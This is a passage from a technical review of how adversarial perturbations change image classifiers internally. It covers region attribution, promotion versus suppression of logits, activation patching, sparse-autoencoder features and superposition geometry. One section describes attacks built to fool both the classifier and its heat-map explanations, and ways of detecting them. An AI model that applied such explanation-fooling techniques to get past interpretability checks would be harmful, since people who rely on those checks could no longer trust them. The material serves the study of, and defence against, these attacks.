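The symbol $\circ$ multiplies each value of the perturbation by the mask's value at the same place. The score is 1 if the whole perturbation lies inside the marked area and 0 if none of it does. The structured attack scored highest and IFGSM lowest, and the order was the same with two other heat-map methods, Grad-CAM++ and RISE.

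A perturbation of equal strength everywhere, however, scores $\sqrt{0.3}$, or 0.55, because 30% of its squared size falls in the marked area. Scores should therefore be compared with 0.55 rather than zero, since this perturbation has no relation to the map. *Structured Adversarial Attack* reports average scores over 500 ImageNet images of 0.65 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.77 for the structured attack. If the marked area was also 30% of the image, it held about 42% and 59% of the squared perturbation. Both attacks perturb the important regions more strongly, but a good part of each perturbation lies elsewhere.

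### Restricting an attack to chosen regions

A stronger test is to let the attacker change only certain regions and see whether the attack still works. Xu and colleagues excluded the least sensitive regions, which together accounted for about 30% of the total sensitivity, and reran each attack on the rest. The table shows the averages for ResNet over 5,000 images.

| Attack | Changed values, before and after | $L_2$ size, before and after | $L_\infty$ size, before and after | Success after |
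|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFGSM | 266,031 → 61,055 | 2.63 → 1.87 | 0.017 → 0.035 | 96.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 268,117 → 21,103 | 0.70 → 0.73 | 0.028 → 0.029 | 100% |
| Elastic-net | 66,584 → 20,147 | 1.52 → 1.23 | 0.234 → 0.096 | 100% |
| Structured | 30,823 → 18,744 | 1.25 → 1.13 | 0.105 → 0.087 | 100% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack kept its perfect success rate while changing about 8% as many values, and the $L_2$ size of its perturbation grew by only 4%. Since the dropped regions held about 30% of the sensitivity, roughly 8% of the image must have held the other 70%. IFGSM needed 23% of its original area, and its success rate still fell. Xu and colleagues conclude that perturbing fewer pixels need not make the perturbation stronger. Most of the measurements support this, but the largest change IFGSM made to any value doubled.

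These results depend on running the attack again. *Structured Adversarial Attack* instead took finished Carlini-Wagner perturbations and deleted the smallest changes until as few values remained as in the structured attack. Only 6.7% of the images still fooled the network. A small set of regions can therefore be enough when the attack is designed for those regions, but most of the deleted changes were necessary in the original perturbation. The two tests also chose what to keep differently, one by sensitivity and the other by size, so re-optimisation alone does not explain the difference between 6.7% and 100%.

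The refinement test supports the total scores but not the split between promotion and suppression, because it ranks regions by the sum of the two. Another test by Xu and colleagues is relevant to the split. They confined a structured attack that changed a "flatworm" into a "knot" to the top 30% of the flatworm's class activation map. The largest regional distortion rose almost fivefold, from 0.25 to 1.2, even though this region should have been a good place to concentrate the attack if attacks worked mainly by erasing the true class.

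Xu and colleagues explain this by the need for promotion, since the original perturbation added evidence for "knot" in a part of the image that the restriction put out of reach. This is reasonable, but the test covers a single image and has no control. Any restriction can force an attack to use a stronger perturbation. Confining the same attack to an equally large area around the knot evidence, or to a random area, would show how much of the increase is due to lost promotion. The test also doesn't show that promotion elsewhere is necessary, because the confined attack may have used a stronger perturbation to promote "knot" inside the flatworm region. Scoring its regions again would show whether it did.

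### Regions that work together

Removing one region at a time gives wrong totals when regions interact. Suppose two regions each raise the target logit by 1 when added alone to the clean image, but raise it by 5 together, perhaps because they complete an edge. Removing either one from the attacked image lowers the logit by 4, so their promotion scores add up to 8 although the total promotion was 5. If instead either region alone raises the logit by 5 and adding the other makes no difference, removing one changes nothing, and both receive the floor value even though they produced all of the promotion.

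A quick check for interaction between regions is to sum all regions' unfloored promotion scores and compare the total with the promotion of the whole perturbation, and likewise for suppression. Passing this check doesn't prove that regions act independently, because overcounting in one place can offset undercounting in another. A second check is to add each region's perturbation to the clean image on its own and compare the resulting score with the score from removing it. In the first case above, adding gives 1 and removing gives 4, and a gap this large is a sign of strong interaction.

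The Shapley value, from game theory, accounts for interactions more thoroughly. It averages a region's contribution over every order in which the regions could be added. Each region gets 2.5 in both of the cases above, and the scores add up to the correct total of 5. The number of combinations doubles with every extra region, so 529 regions have far too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated Shapley values from random samples of combinations.

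Wang and colleagues also used the values to find parts of a perturbation that work together. If a group of pixels has a higher value as a single unit than its members' separate values combined, the pixels cooperate, and if it has a lower value, they conflict. They divided each perturbation into components by repeatedly merging neighbouring pixels that strongly cooperated or conflicted. The components didn't match recognisable objects well. In a portrait, for example, one component covered the neck, the hair and other areas with no clear meaning. Square regions and regions drawn around objects both cut across such components.

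Wang and colleagues then removed each component whole and checked whether the true or the target logit changed more. They tested three sizes of ResNet on two datasets, with and without adversarial training. The share of components that mainly affected the true logit was 32% to 63% in the normal networks and 48% to 83% in the adversarially trained ones, and it was higher with adversarial training in all six comparisons. However, their measure uses absolute changes, so a component that raised the true logit would also count as suppressing it.

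Wang and colleagues describe only the perturbations that a standard attack found. Their result can therefore be true even though Ma and colleagues found that promotion alone beat the full margin loss on four of five adversarially trained networks.

### The effect of a constant added to every logit

A more basic objection is that the ratio depends on raw logits, which the predictions don't uniquely determine. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged, even if that number varies from image to image. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that such an addition can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss or its gradient. An attack on the loss would therefore produce the same perturbation before and after the addition, but the region scores could differ.

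Suppose we modify the network to add the same number to every logit, and this number is 1.2 lower when any one of the three regions from the first table is restored than under the full attack. The true logit then recovers by 1.2 less, and the target logit falls by 1.2 more.

| | Original scores (suppression, promotion) | Original ratio | Scores after the shift | Ratio after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
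| Region A | 3.0, 0.6 | −2.3 | 1.8, 1.8 | 0 |
| Region B | 0.5, 4.0 | 3.0 | −0.7, 5.2 | Depends on the floor |
| Region C | 1.5, 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.3, 3.2 | 3.4 |

Region A changes from suppression-dominated to balanced, and region C from balanced to promotion-dominated, even though the network's predictions are the same. The sum of the two scores stays the same until a score becomes negative. For region B, the floor replaces −0.7 with a small positive number, which raises its sensitivity from 4.5 to about 5.2. Wang and colleagues' Shapley values avoid the problem because they use the target logit minus the true logit, but their split of components into two types still has it.

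Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect on a real network, VGG19. They added ten times the sum of the activations in the top-left corner of the last pooling layer to every logit. The predictions stayed the same, but heat maps made with Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients of a logit in place of the class weights, now highlighted the top-left corner instead of a football in one picture and a dog in another. Further training wouldn't remove the addition, because it doesn't affect the loss. Lerma and Lucas suggest that a similar shift could also arise by accident during ordinary training, though they built this one on purpose.

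They recommend computing heat maps from probabilities, which don't change when the same constant is added to every logit. For region scores, using probabilities would bring back a different problem, because the true class's probability also falls under pure promotion. Mean-centred logits, already suggested for whole perturbations, avoid both problems because the constant cancels. *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) includes a proof that adding a common constant is the only change to the logits that leaves the softmax output unchanged, so centring removes the whole ambiguity.

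If restoring region A changes only the true and target logits of a 1,000-class network, the average logit rises by (3.0 − 0.6)/1,000, or 0.0024. The centred scores are then 2.998 and 0.602, and the ratio is −2.3, in both the original and the modified network.

Centring still requires choosing which classes to average, and the choice matters more when there are few classes. With three classes, the average rises by 0.8 and the centred scores become 2.2 and 1.4. Their ratio is −0.7, so region A is now balanced. The label changes because the scores are now relative to the average class, and the true and target logits make up two-thirds of that average. Averaging only the other classes would cancel the shift just as well and give 3.0 and 0.6 again. The safest labels are those that stay the same under raw logits and both kinds of centring.

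The class activation maps have the same weakness. Adding one list of numbers to every class's weights adds the same heat map to every class's map without changing the predictions. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tested this kind of change, combined with a change of coordinates in the hidden layer, on 1,000 random hidden states and 100 variants of a ten-class output layer. No probability changed by more than about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, which is rounding error. Subtracting the average of the class weights before drawing the maps removes the ambiguity here too.

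### Attacks that also fool the heat map

An attacker can also manipulate heat maps without changing the network. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) added a second term to the attack's loss that penalises the difference between the attacked image's heat map and one the attacker chooses. They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images with two networks and four heat-map methods. The attack made the network choose the target class at least 96% of the time for every combination, and 100% of the time with class activation maps. The attacked images' heat maps looked much like those of the clean images.

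The attacker could even choose a map unrelated to the image. When Zhang and colleagues targeted a random patch in a class activation map, the resulting map differed from the target by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and from the clean image's map by 0.50. A heat map in the right place is therefore weak evidence that an image is unaltered. Comparing maps from several methods makes the attack harder to hide, since perturbations made to fool one method usually worked less well on the others. But an attacker who knows which methods are in use can include them all in the loss.

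Xu and colleagues replied that these attacks preserve the map only for the class that the network predicts. Their own results showed changes in the maps of both the true and the target class, so they proposed checking both, or even all classes. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues later showed why this is harder to evade. The values in a class activation map add up to the logit. If a clean image has logits of 4 for cat and 2 for dog, an attack that makes "dog" win must close the gap of 2, so the absolute changes in the two maps must add up to at least 2. Averaged over the two maps, this gives

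$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert F(x, y) - F(x', y) \rVert_1 + \lVert F(x, t) - F(x', t) \rVert_1\right) \geq \frac{1}{2}\left(z_y(x) - z_t(x)\right)$$

where the $L_1$ size $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The limit holds for any successful perturbation, however large its budget. In experiments by Boopathy and colleagues, an attack that preserved only the true class's map changed the target's map even more than ordinary PGD did. When the attack tried to preserve both maps, the combined change stayed large even as the budget grew.

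This comparison works well for analysing a known attack, when both versions of the image are available. It is less useful for detecting attacks on incoming images, because it needs the maps of the original. The guaranteed change is also small for images with a small margin, which are the easiest to attack.

### Watching single locations change class

When a network averages over locations before its last layer, one can split its logits exactly by location without removing anything. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applied the last layer to each location separately and averaged afterwards. Because that layer is linear, the average of the local logits equals the logits of the whole image. This gives a class activation map for every class at once and a predicted class for each location. For ResNet-50 with 224 by 224 pixel images, the grid has 49 locations.

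Karjauv ran a targeted PGD attack for 20 steps with "sombrero" as the target and recorded the predicted class at each location after every step. Some locations flipped to "sombrero" during the attack, while others kept their earlier labels. The image's prediction changed once the evidence from the flipped locations outweighed the rest in the average.

We can use the same grid to measure promotion and suppression. In this example with four locations, the perturbation adds evidence for "dog" at two locations and removes a little evidence for "cat" at the other two.

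| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat logit, clean → attacked | 6 → 5 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 4 → 3.5 |
| Dog logit, clean → attacked | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 7 | 1 → 6 | 2 → 4.5 |

The total suppression is 0.5 and the total promotion is 2.5, which are the averages of the local changes. Locations 3 and 4 flip to "dog", and so does the whole image. The number of flipped locations doesn't decide the outcome, because raising the dog logit by 10 at location 4 alone would give the same average with only one flip. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change any local label, but it changes the local amounts of promotion and suppression, so these amounts also need centring.

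Local labels also need to be compared with those for the clean image, because many are wrong before any attack. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 gave the correct class for at least one location on the object in 94.3% of images, but for only 33.7% of all locations on the object.

The exact split applies to locations in the last layer, which don't correspond exactly to patches of pixels. Each location in a convolutional network draws on a wide, overlapping area of the image, so a change in one place can affect several local predictions. Transformers mix information more widely, passing it between all parts of the image. Swin, a transformer that Karjauv tested, predicted the object's class somewhere in the background of 89.2% of images, but only 35.8% when the object was covered. A background location may therefore flip because of a perturbation on the object. Removing regions from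 the perturbation is a more direct way to find the responsible pixels, while local logits are better for showing how their effects add up in the final prediction. Karjauv illustrated the attack with a single image, so it is not yet known whether flips usually spread in the same way across images, targets and networks.

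## Following the change through hidden units

Region scores show only where a perturbation acts. Comparing hidden units' activations on the clean and attacked images can show what the network responds to there, if the analyst knows what each unit normally responds to.

### Labelling units by network dissection

Network dissection gives single units labels such as "lamp" or "blue". The method, described in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), measures how well each unit's activations align with known visual concepts. Xu and colleagues took the concepts from Broden, a dataset of images labelled pixel by pixel for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes.

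The analyst runs the images through the network, enlarges each activation map to the size of the image, and finds the value that the unit exceeds at only 5% of locations across the whole dataset. The locations above this threshold form a mask, $M_k(x)$ for unit $k$ and image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$, the match between the two is their intersection over union:

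$$\mathrm{IoU}(k, c) = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if this value is above 0.04. Suppose a unit's masks cover 50,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 20,000, and 10,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 60,000 pixels, so the value is 10,000/60,000, or about 0.17, well above the cut-off. If lamps are its best match, the unit is labelled a lamp detector, even though only a fifth of its strongest responses fall on lamps and half of the lamp pixels are outside its masks.

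Large concepts can also pass by chance. A mask placed at random on 5% of the pixels has an expected overlap of about 0.04 with any concept that covers a sixth of the image. Using only the top 1% of activations avoids this, because a random mask of that size has an expected overlap of no more than 0.01 with a concept of any size.

The 2017 paper also found that single units matched concepts better than random directions in the same layer did. This finding gives some support for studying units one at a time. It is based on labelled pixels, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had compared top-ranked images.

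### How much each unit changes under attack

Xu and colleagues measured a unit's sensitivity by how much its mask changes between a clean image and the attacked version:

$$v(k) = \mathbb{E}_{(x, x')} \left[ \lVert M_k(x) - M_k(x') \rVert_2 \right]$$

The masks contain only zeros and ones, so for a single pair of images this value is the square root of the number of pixels that enter or leave the mask. If an attack removes 60 pixels from a unit's mask and adds 300 elsewhere, the value is about 19. Xu and colleagues used masks rather than raw activations because typical activation sizes differ between layers.

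The threshold hides some changes and exaggerates others. If it is 5, a fall in activation from 20 to 6 leaves the mask unchanged, while a rise from 4.9 to 5.1 changes it. The square root also favours units that change a little on every image. Flipping 100 pixels in every image gives a sensitivity of 10, but flipping 10,000 pixels in one image out of 100 gives only 1, although the total is the same. A detector of a rare object could therefore rank low even if attacks affect it strongly. Finally, the measure treats lost and gained pixels alike. Counting them separately would show whether the attack suppressed or promoted the unit.

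To test whether sensitive units tend to have recognisable meanings, Xu and colleagues attacked Broden images with untargeted PGD and ranked the units in four layers of ResNet-152 by sensitivity. They took the top $N$ units in each layer, with $N$ between 10 and 100, and added up their interpretability scores, where a unit's score is its overlap averaged over all concepts. They compared this total with the totals for $N$ units drawn at random.

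| Layer | Units | Share of the layer in the top 100 | Link between sensitivity and interpretability | Typical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2_3 | 256 | 39% | Weaker | Colours, textures |
| conv3_8 | 512 | 20% | Weaker | Colours, textures |
| conv4_36 | 1,024 | 10% | Stronger | Objects, parts |
| conv5_3 | 2,048 | 5% | Stronger | Objects, parts |

In most combinations of layer and $N$, the sensitive units were significantly more interpretable than random ones (p < 0.05), and the difference became more significant as $N$ grew. Xu and colleagues suggest that the link between sensitivity and interpretability is weaker in early layers because the changes there are too subtle to affect a unit's recognisable meaning.

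The p-values are good evidence that a link exists, but they don't measure its strength well. A larger $N$ makes the same average difference easier to detect, and the top 100 units are a much larger share of an early layer than of a late one. Averaging the overlap over all concepts can also rank a unit that detects no particular concept above one that detects a single concept. With 1,000 concepts, a unit that overlaps 0.2 with lamps and with nothing else scores 0.0002, while a unit that overlaps 0.005 with each of 100 concepts scores 0.0005.

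Xu and colleagues followed two attacks through the same four layers, the change from table lamp to "studio couch" described earlier and one from airliner to "seashore". As with the lamp and sofa units, aeroplane detectors responded less in the deepest layer, while responses from beach detectors appeared or grew. In the earliest layer, a detector of orange, which Xu and colleagues connect with lamplight, responded less to the attacked lamp image. A detector of blue responded clearly to both versions of the airliner image, since blue suits both sky and sea. These responses would be expected if attacks mainly change the evidence that separates the two classes, because evidence shared by both has little effect on the margin.

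Two different measurements, the region scores and the hidden-unit activations, showed the same change in the airliner image. Regions dominated by suppression matched the area where the aeroplane detector had been active, and regions dominated by promotion matched the area where the beach detector became active. Two selected images can't show how common this pattern is.

### Attacks on a scene classifier

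Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) provide evidence from more images in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They took a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and ranked its units by importance to each class. To measure a unit's importance to a class, they set only that unit's output to zero and recorded how much worse the network became at telling the class from all the others.

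Of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, the four most important for recognizing ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing larger groups of units gave the following accuracies.

| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance: 50%) | All 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
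| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

A small group of units was thus necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts. The same held across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average.

Bau and colleagues then used the Carlini-Wagner attack to make the network label a ski resort as a bedroom. The detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active. Detectors of beds, people's heads and sofas became more active in places where the picture contained none of these things. Across 1,000 images attacked towards various targets, the units whose peak activation changed most on average were those most important to the true and target classes. These averages use absolute changes, so only the ski resort example shows which units became more active and which became less active.

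These results suggest an explanation for the link Xu and colleagues found between sensitivity and interpretability. Bau and colleagues also report that units important to many classes match labelled concepts better than other units do. An attack that follows the gradients of the logits should mostly change units that affect those logits, and such units tend to be interpretable. The two properties could then occur together without either causing the other.

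### Attacks aimed at units

Some attacks target specific hidden features instead of using a loss on the logits. They are usually designed to fool networks whose weights the attacker can't see. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, estimate how much each feature in a middle layer supports the true class. They average over many partly masked copies of the image to reduce the effect of a single network's quirks. The attack then suppresses the important features and promotes the trivial ones, which count against the true class.

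Here, "promoting" a feature means raising its activation, not favoring a target class, since the attack has none. Promoting features that count against the true class and suppressing features that support it are both meant to lower the true class's logit, although the attack succeeds only if the network predicts another class.

Perturbations made this way on Inception-v3 fooled ResNet-50 on 70.4% of images, compared with 42.6% for an attack that distorted a middle layer without regard to feature importance. This suggests that the two networks rely on some of the same object features, although averaging over masked copies may account for part of the gain.

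Attacks on a whole layer can also leave most of its units nearly unchanged. *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) examined LTP, an earlier method that trains a second network to produce perturbations that move a layer's activations as far as possible from their clean values. In a VGG-16 layer with 512 units, one unit changed drastically and a handful changed moderately, while about 424 units (83%) were largely unaffected. The eight units that changed most all responded to circular textures. The perturbations contained a similar circular pattern, which was nearly the same for every image.

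This concentration results partly from LTP's loss, which is a squared distance. One unit that moves by 10 adds 100 to the loss, while 100 units that each move by 0.5 add only 25 in total. The loss therefore favors pushing one unit very far, whether or not the other units are also vulnerable.

Nakka and Alahi's own attacks show that some of the other units are vulnerable too. They trained a separate perturbation generator for each unit and kept the 40 that worked best on a network held out for this choice. The best generator fooled 16 convolutional networks on 84.0% of images on average, compared with 71.5% for LTP. When the attacker could try ten generators per image, the figure rose to 93.9%. A single perturbation may thus act through very few units, even though other attacks could succeed through many more. How many more is uncertain, because the 40 units were chosen for their success.

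### Describing an attack with a sparse autoencoder

If features are directions rather than units, an analyst needs a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, express the activations $h$ as

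$$h = \sum_j f_j n_j + b + e$$

where $n_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $f_j$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant and $e$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training makes $e$ small while penalising the sum of the activities, which keeps most of them at zero. An image of a husky might come out as 4 times a "fur" direction plus 1.5 times a "snow" direction and a small remainder. The training uses no concept labels, so the analyst has to work out what each direction means, usually from the images that activate it most.

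Stevinson and colleagues used such autoencoders to examine attacks on a 12-layer version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP can classify an image by finding the class name whose text representation is closest to the image's. The autoencoders express 768 activations in terms of a dictionary of 49,152 features. The researchers analyzed 10,000 pairs of original and successfully attacked images, where the attacks had an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.02.

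An autoencoder trained on ordinary images might filter out the unusual activations that an attack produces, in which case its features would describe an attack that no longer worked. To check this, Stevinson and colleagues replaced one layer's activations at a time with the autoencoder's reconstructions and ran the rest of the network on them. Without an autoencoder, accuracy was 1.00 on clean images, 0.00 on attacked images and 0.98 on images with random noise.

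| Accuracy with the autoencoder inserted | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Attacked images | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Images with random noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

Accuracy on the attacked images stayed between 0.01 and 0.11, so enough of the attack survives to keep nearly all of them misclassified. The result for layer 11 is less reliable because its autoencoder also causes errors on 14% of the clean images. A stronger check would record how often the attacked images keep the same wrong label, since low accuracy alone doesn't show whether the attack survived intact or the autoencoder turned it into a different error.

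Stevinson and colleagues then plotted histograms for clean, attacked and noisy images at several layers. The histograms compare the number of active features, their average activity, and the overlap between the features active for the clean image and those active for the altered one. The noisy images are a useful control because any change to an image alters some features.

Stevinson and colleagues present these plots as exploratory. The plots don't identify the features that changed or connect them with the true or target class, so they leave the main question about promotion and suppression open. Suppose 100 features are active on a clean image and 100 on the attacked one, with 80 in common. The overlap is the same whether the 20 lost features represented the object or the grass behind it. The counts also depend on the threshold for treating a feature as active, which is 0.1 in some plots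 and 0.001 in others. With a threshold of 0.1, a feature that rises from 0.09 to 0.11 counts as new, while one that rises from 1 to 10 doesn't change the overlap.

### Autoencoder studies from 2026

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) identifies particular features that respond to attacks. It uses autoencoders with 32,768 features and a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The researchers ranked the features by how much more active they were on attacked images than on clean ones, then flagged a new image if it activated unusually many of the top 256. On a kind of image not used to choose the features, a version combining three layers caught 96.2% of attacked images on average, and 93.1% of the images it flagged had been attacked.

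Detection became stable only with at least 128 features. A detector has to work across many images, and different images may activate different features, so this result is compatible with the single dominant unit that Nakka and Alahi found. The ranking selects only features that become more active. A feature that an attack switches off gets a negative score, so the method can miss suppression entirely.

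In the first vision layer, three attacks activated many of the same features, but in deeper layers one of them shared fewer with the other two. First-layer features chosen using that attack detected 83% to 98% of the images altered by the other two. Features chosen the same way from the layer that passes visual information to the language model detected only 28% to 58%. The paper suggests that early layers respond to fine textures common to the attacks, while deeper layers reflect the broader changes that each attack produces. If so, the features that best detect an attack may be little help in explaining how it changes the answer.

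*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained on blurred and noisy images, not attacked ones. Training on strongly blurred images raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, but the similarity between the autoencoder features of clean and blurred images had almost the same distribution before and after training. Gao and colleagues conclude that the improvement may not depend on fundamental changes in the learned features. A similarity score taken over the whole dictionary may also have missed a few changes that matter.

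### Which changes cause the error

A unit can change a lot without affecting the prediction, because later layers may not use it or other units may cancel its effect. Activation patching tests whether the change matters. As *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) explains, the analyst runs the network on a clean and a corrupted input, copies a chosen activation from the clean run into the corrupted one, and checks whether the correct answer's score rises relative to the wrong answer's.

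For an adversarial image, each unit gets a suppression score and a promotion score. The analyst computes these like the region scores, but without the floor, and restores the unit's clean activation map instead of a region's pixels.

Suppose an attack on an image of a lamp leaves the logit for the true class, "lamp", at 6 and the logit for the target class, "sofa", at 12. Restoring four units, one at a time, might give these results.

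| Unit | Mask change on this image | True logit after restoring | Target logit after restoring | Suppression | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 20 | 8.5 | 11.8 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Sofa | 30 | 5.9 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 3.4 |
| Stripes | 50 | 6.1 | 11.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wood | 5 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

The wood unit accounts for a good part of the promotion even though it changes least, while the stripes unit, which changes most, has little effect. Restoring only one unit does not correct the prediction. The scores of the lamp, sofa and wood units total 8.7, so restoring all three would close the gap of 6 if their effects were additive. Units can interact, as regions can, so the analyst has to test the three together. As a control, the analyst can restore three random units with similar mask changes.

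The calculation is simpler for the final activations of a network that averages over locations before its last layer. There, a unit's effect on a logit is exactly the change in its average activation times its weight for that class, so there is no need to run the network again. If the lamp unit's average falls by 4 and its weight for "lamp" is 0.5, the unit lowers the lamp logit by 2.

Bau and colleagues instead set units to zero on clean images. This shows which units the network needs to recognise a class, but not which units an attack needs in order to change the answer. Zeroing units on attacked images would not fully identify the units an attack needs. Suppose an attack reduces the lamp unit from 5 to 1 and raises the sofa unit from 1 to 5, and each has a weight of 1 for its own class. Restoring the lamp unit to 5 raises the lamp logit by 4, but zeroing it lowers the logit by another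 1. Zeroing the sofa unit undoes the promotion but also removes the unit's normal activity. Removal can therefore reverse promotion but not the suppression of units that support the true class, which also limits how well masking sensitive units can work as a defence.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in some cases, patching any single component of a simplified network changes the decision but removing any single component doesn't. Patching depends on the difference between a component's values in the two runs, while removal depends on its value in the run under study.

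A successful patch doesn't identify a unique cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates this with a transformer that classifies pictures of sounds. Copying the output of any one of the first three feed-forward modules (blocks of ordinary layers inside the transformer) from a "vacuum cleaner" run was enough to change the prediction from "rain" to "vacuum cleaner". For attacks, it is therefore worth patching in both directions. Restoring a unit's clean activation in the attacked run shows whether the error depends on that unit's change, and copying its attacked activation into the clean run shows whether the change alone is enough to cause an error.

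Patching also works for directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats patching a single neuron as a special case of patching a subspace, so an analyst can restore the value along one direction and leave the rest of the layer unchanged. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) uses a related intervention against typographic attacks, in which someone adds misleading text to an image. It estimates the direction of the corruption from pairs of clean and corrupted images and removes that direction from the activations.

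Such tests are especially important for autoencoder features, since many may have little effect on the output. Joseph and colleagues forced features in CLIP to high values one at a time and found that typically only 10% to 15% of those in the deeper layers clearly affected its predictions. In the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they tested did. Some of the others may matter only in combination, so the analyst should also restore groups of features, keeping the remainder $e$ at its value from the attacked run. Otherwise the autoencoder's errors, which Stevinson and colleagues found to be substantial at layer 11, would mix with the effect of the restored features.

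## Predicting which classes rise and fall from the geometry of the model's features

Restoring units one at a time identifies the changes that caused an error, but only after the attack. The last layer's weights allow some prediction beforehand, because the angles between the classes' weight vectors determine how moving the features towards one class changes the logits of the others.

### Superposition and interference

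In a space of $m$ dimensions, at most $m$ directions can be at right angles to one another. A network that represents more features than this must give some of them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. If $a_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1, the hidden activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. The reading along the direction of feature $j$ is then

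$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own activity. The sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $v_j$. For example, activating one feature by 1 raises the reading of another by 0.8 if their overlap is 0.8, and lowers it by 0.6 if their overlap is −0.6.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second condition, that some decoder must still be able to recover the features' values. This is possible when features are sparse, meaning they are zero on most inputs. Suppose one activation stores two features, the first as positive numbers and the second as negative numbers. A ReLU recovers the first, and a ReLU applied to the negated activation recovers the second. Both recovered values are exact unless the two features are active together. A linear readout leaves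 at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the total interference stays small. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that a network can also learn negative constants that cancel small amounts of interference. An attacker can get past both protections by changing many features slightly. Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each. An ordinary input that activates two of the others by 1 adds 0.2 to the feature's reading, while an attack that raises all 100 by 0.05 adds 0.5.

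In many classifiers, the classes themselves are in superposition. For example, ResNet-18 computes its 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 activations. Stevinson and colleagues studied this final layer because its weights are the class directions, so they didn't need a sparse autoencoder to find them.

### The best perturbation in a linear network

Stevinson and colleagues derived the best perturbation for a network with two linear steps. An encoder $W_e$ turns the input into hidden activations, $h = W_e x$, and each logit is $z_c = w_c \cdot h$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the gap between the target and true logits by

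$$(w_t - w_y) \cdot W_e \delta = \delta \cdot W_e^\top (w_t - w_y)$$

For a given length of $\delta$, this product is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as the vector it multiplies. With an $L_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the best perturbation is therefore

$$\delta^* = \epsilon \, \frac{W_e^\top (w_t - w_y)}{\lVert W_e^\top (w_t - w_y) \rVert_2}$$

If this moves the hidden activations along $w_t - w_y$, the logit of any class $c$ changes in proportion to its overlap with that difference:

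$$r_c = w_c \cdot w_t - w_c \cdot w_y$$

A bystander (a class that is neither the true class nor the target) rises if it overlaps more with the target than with the true class, and falls if it overlaps less. An analyst can calculate these overlaps from the last layer's weights, without using an image or running an attack.

The formula also predicts the split between promotion and suppression. Promotion is proportional to $\lVert w_t \rVert^2 - w_t \cdot w_y$ and suppression to $\lVert w_y \rVert^2 - w_t \cdot w_y$, so the two are equal if the class vectors have the same length. If the vectors are at right angles and have lengths 1.5 for the target and 1 for the true class, promotion is 2.25 times suppression, which gives a promotion-suppression ratio of $\log_2 2.25$, or about 1.2.

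The encoder can change these proportions. The best perturbation moves the hidden activations along $W_e W_e^\top (w_t - w_y)$. This direction is parallel to $w_t - w_y$ for every pair of classes only if the encoder is equally sensitive in all hidden directions. Suppose the true class is (1, 0), the target is (0, 1), and the encoder is twice as sensitive in the first hidden dimension as in the second. The activations then move along (−4, 1) instead of (−1, 1), so the perturbation suppresses the true class four times as much as it promotes the target.

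As with class activation maps, adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the $r_c$ equally. The order of the bystander classes is therefore meaningful without adjustment, but the signs of their $r_c$ are meaningful only after subtracting the average class vector from each class's weights.

### When a larger step misses its target

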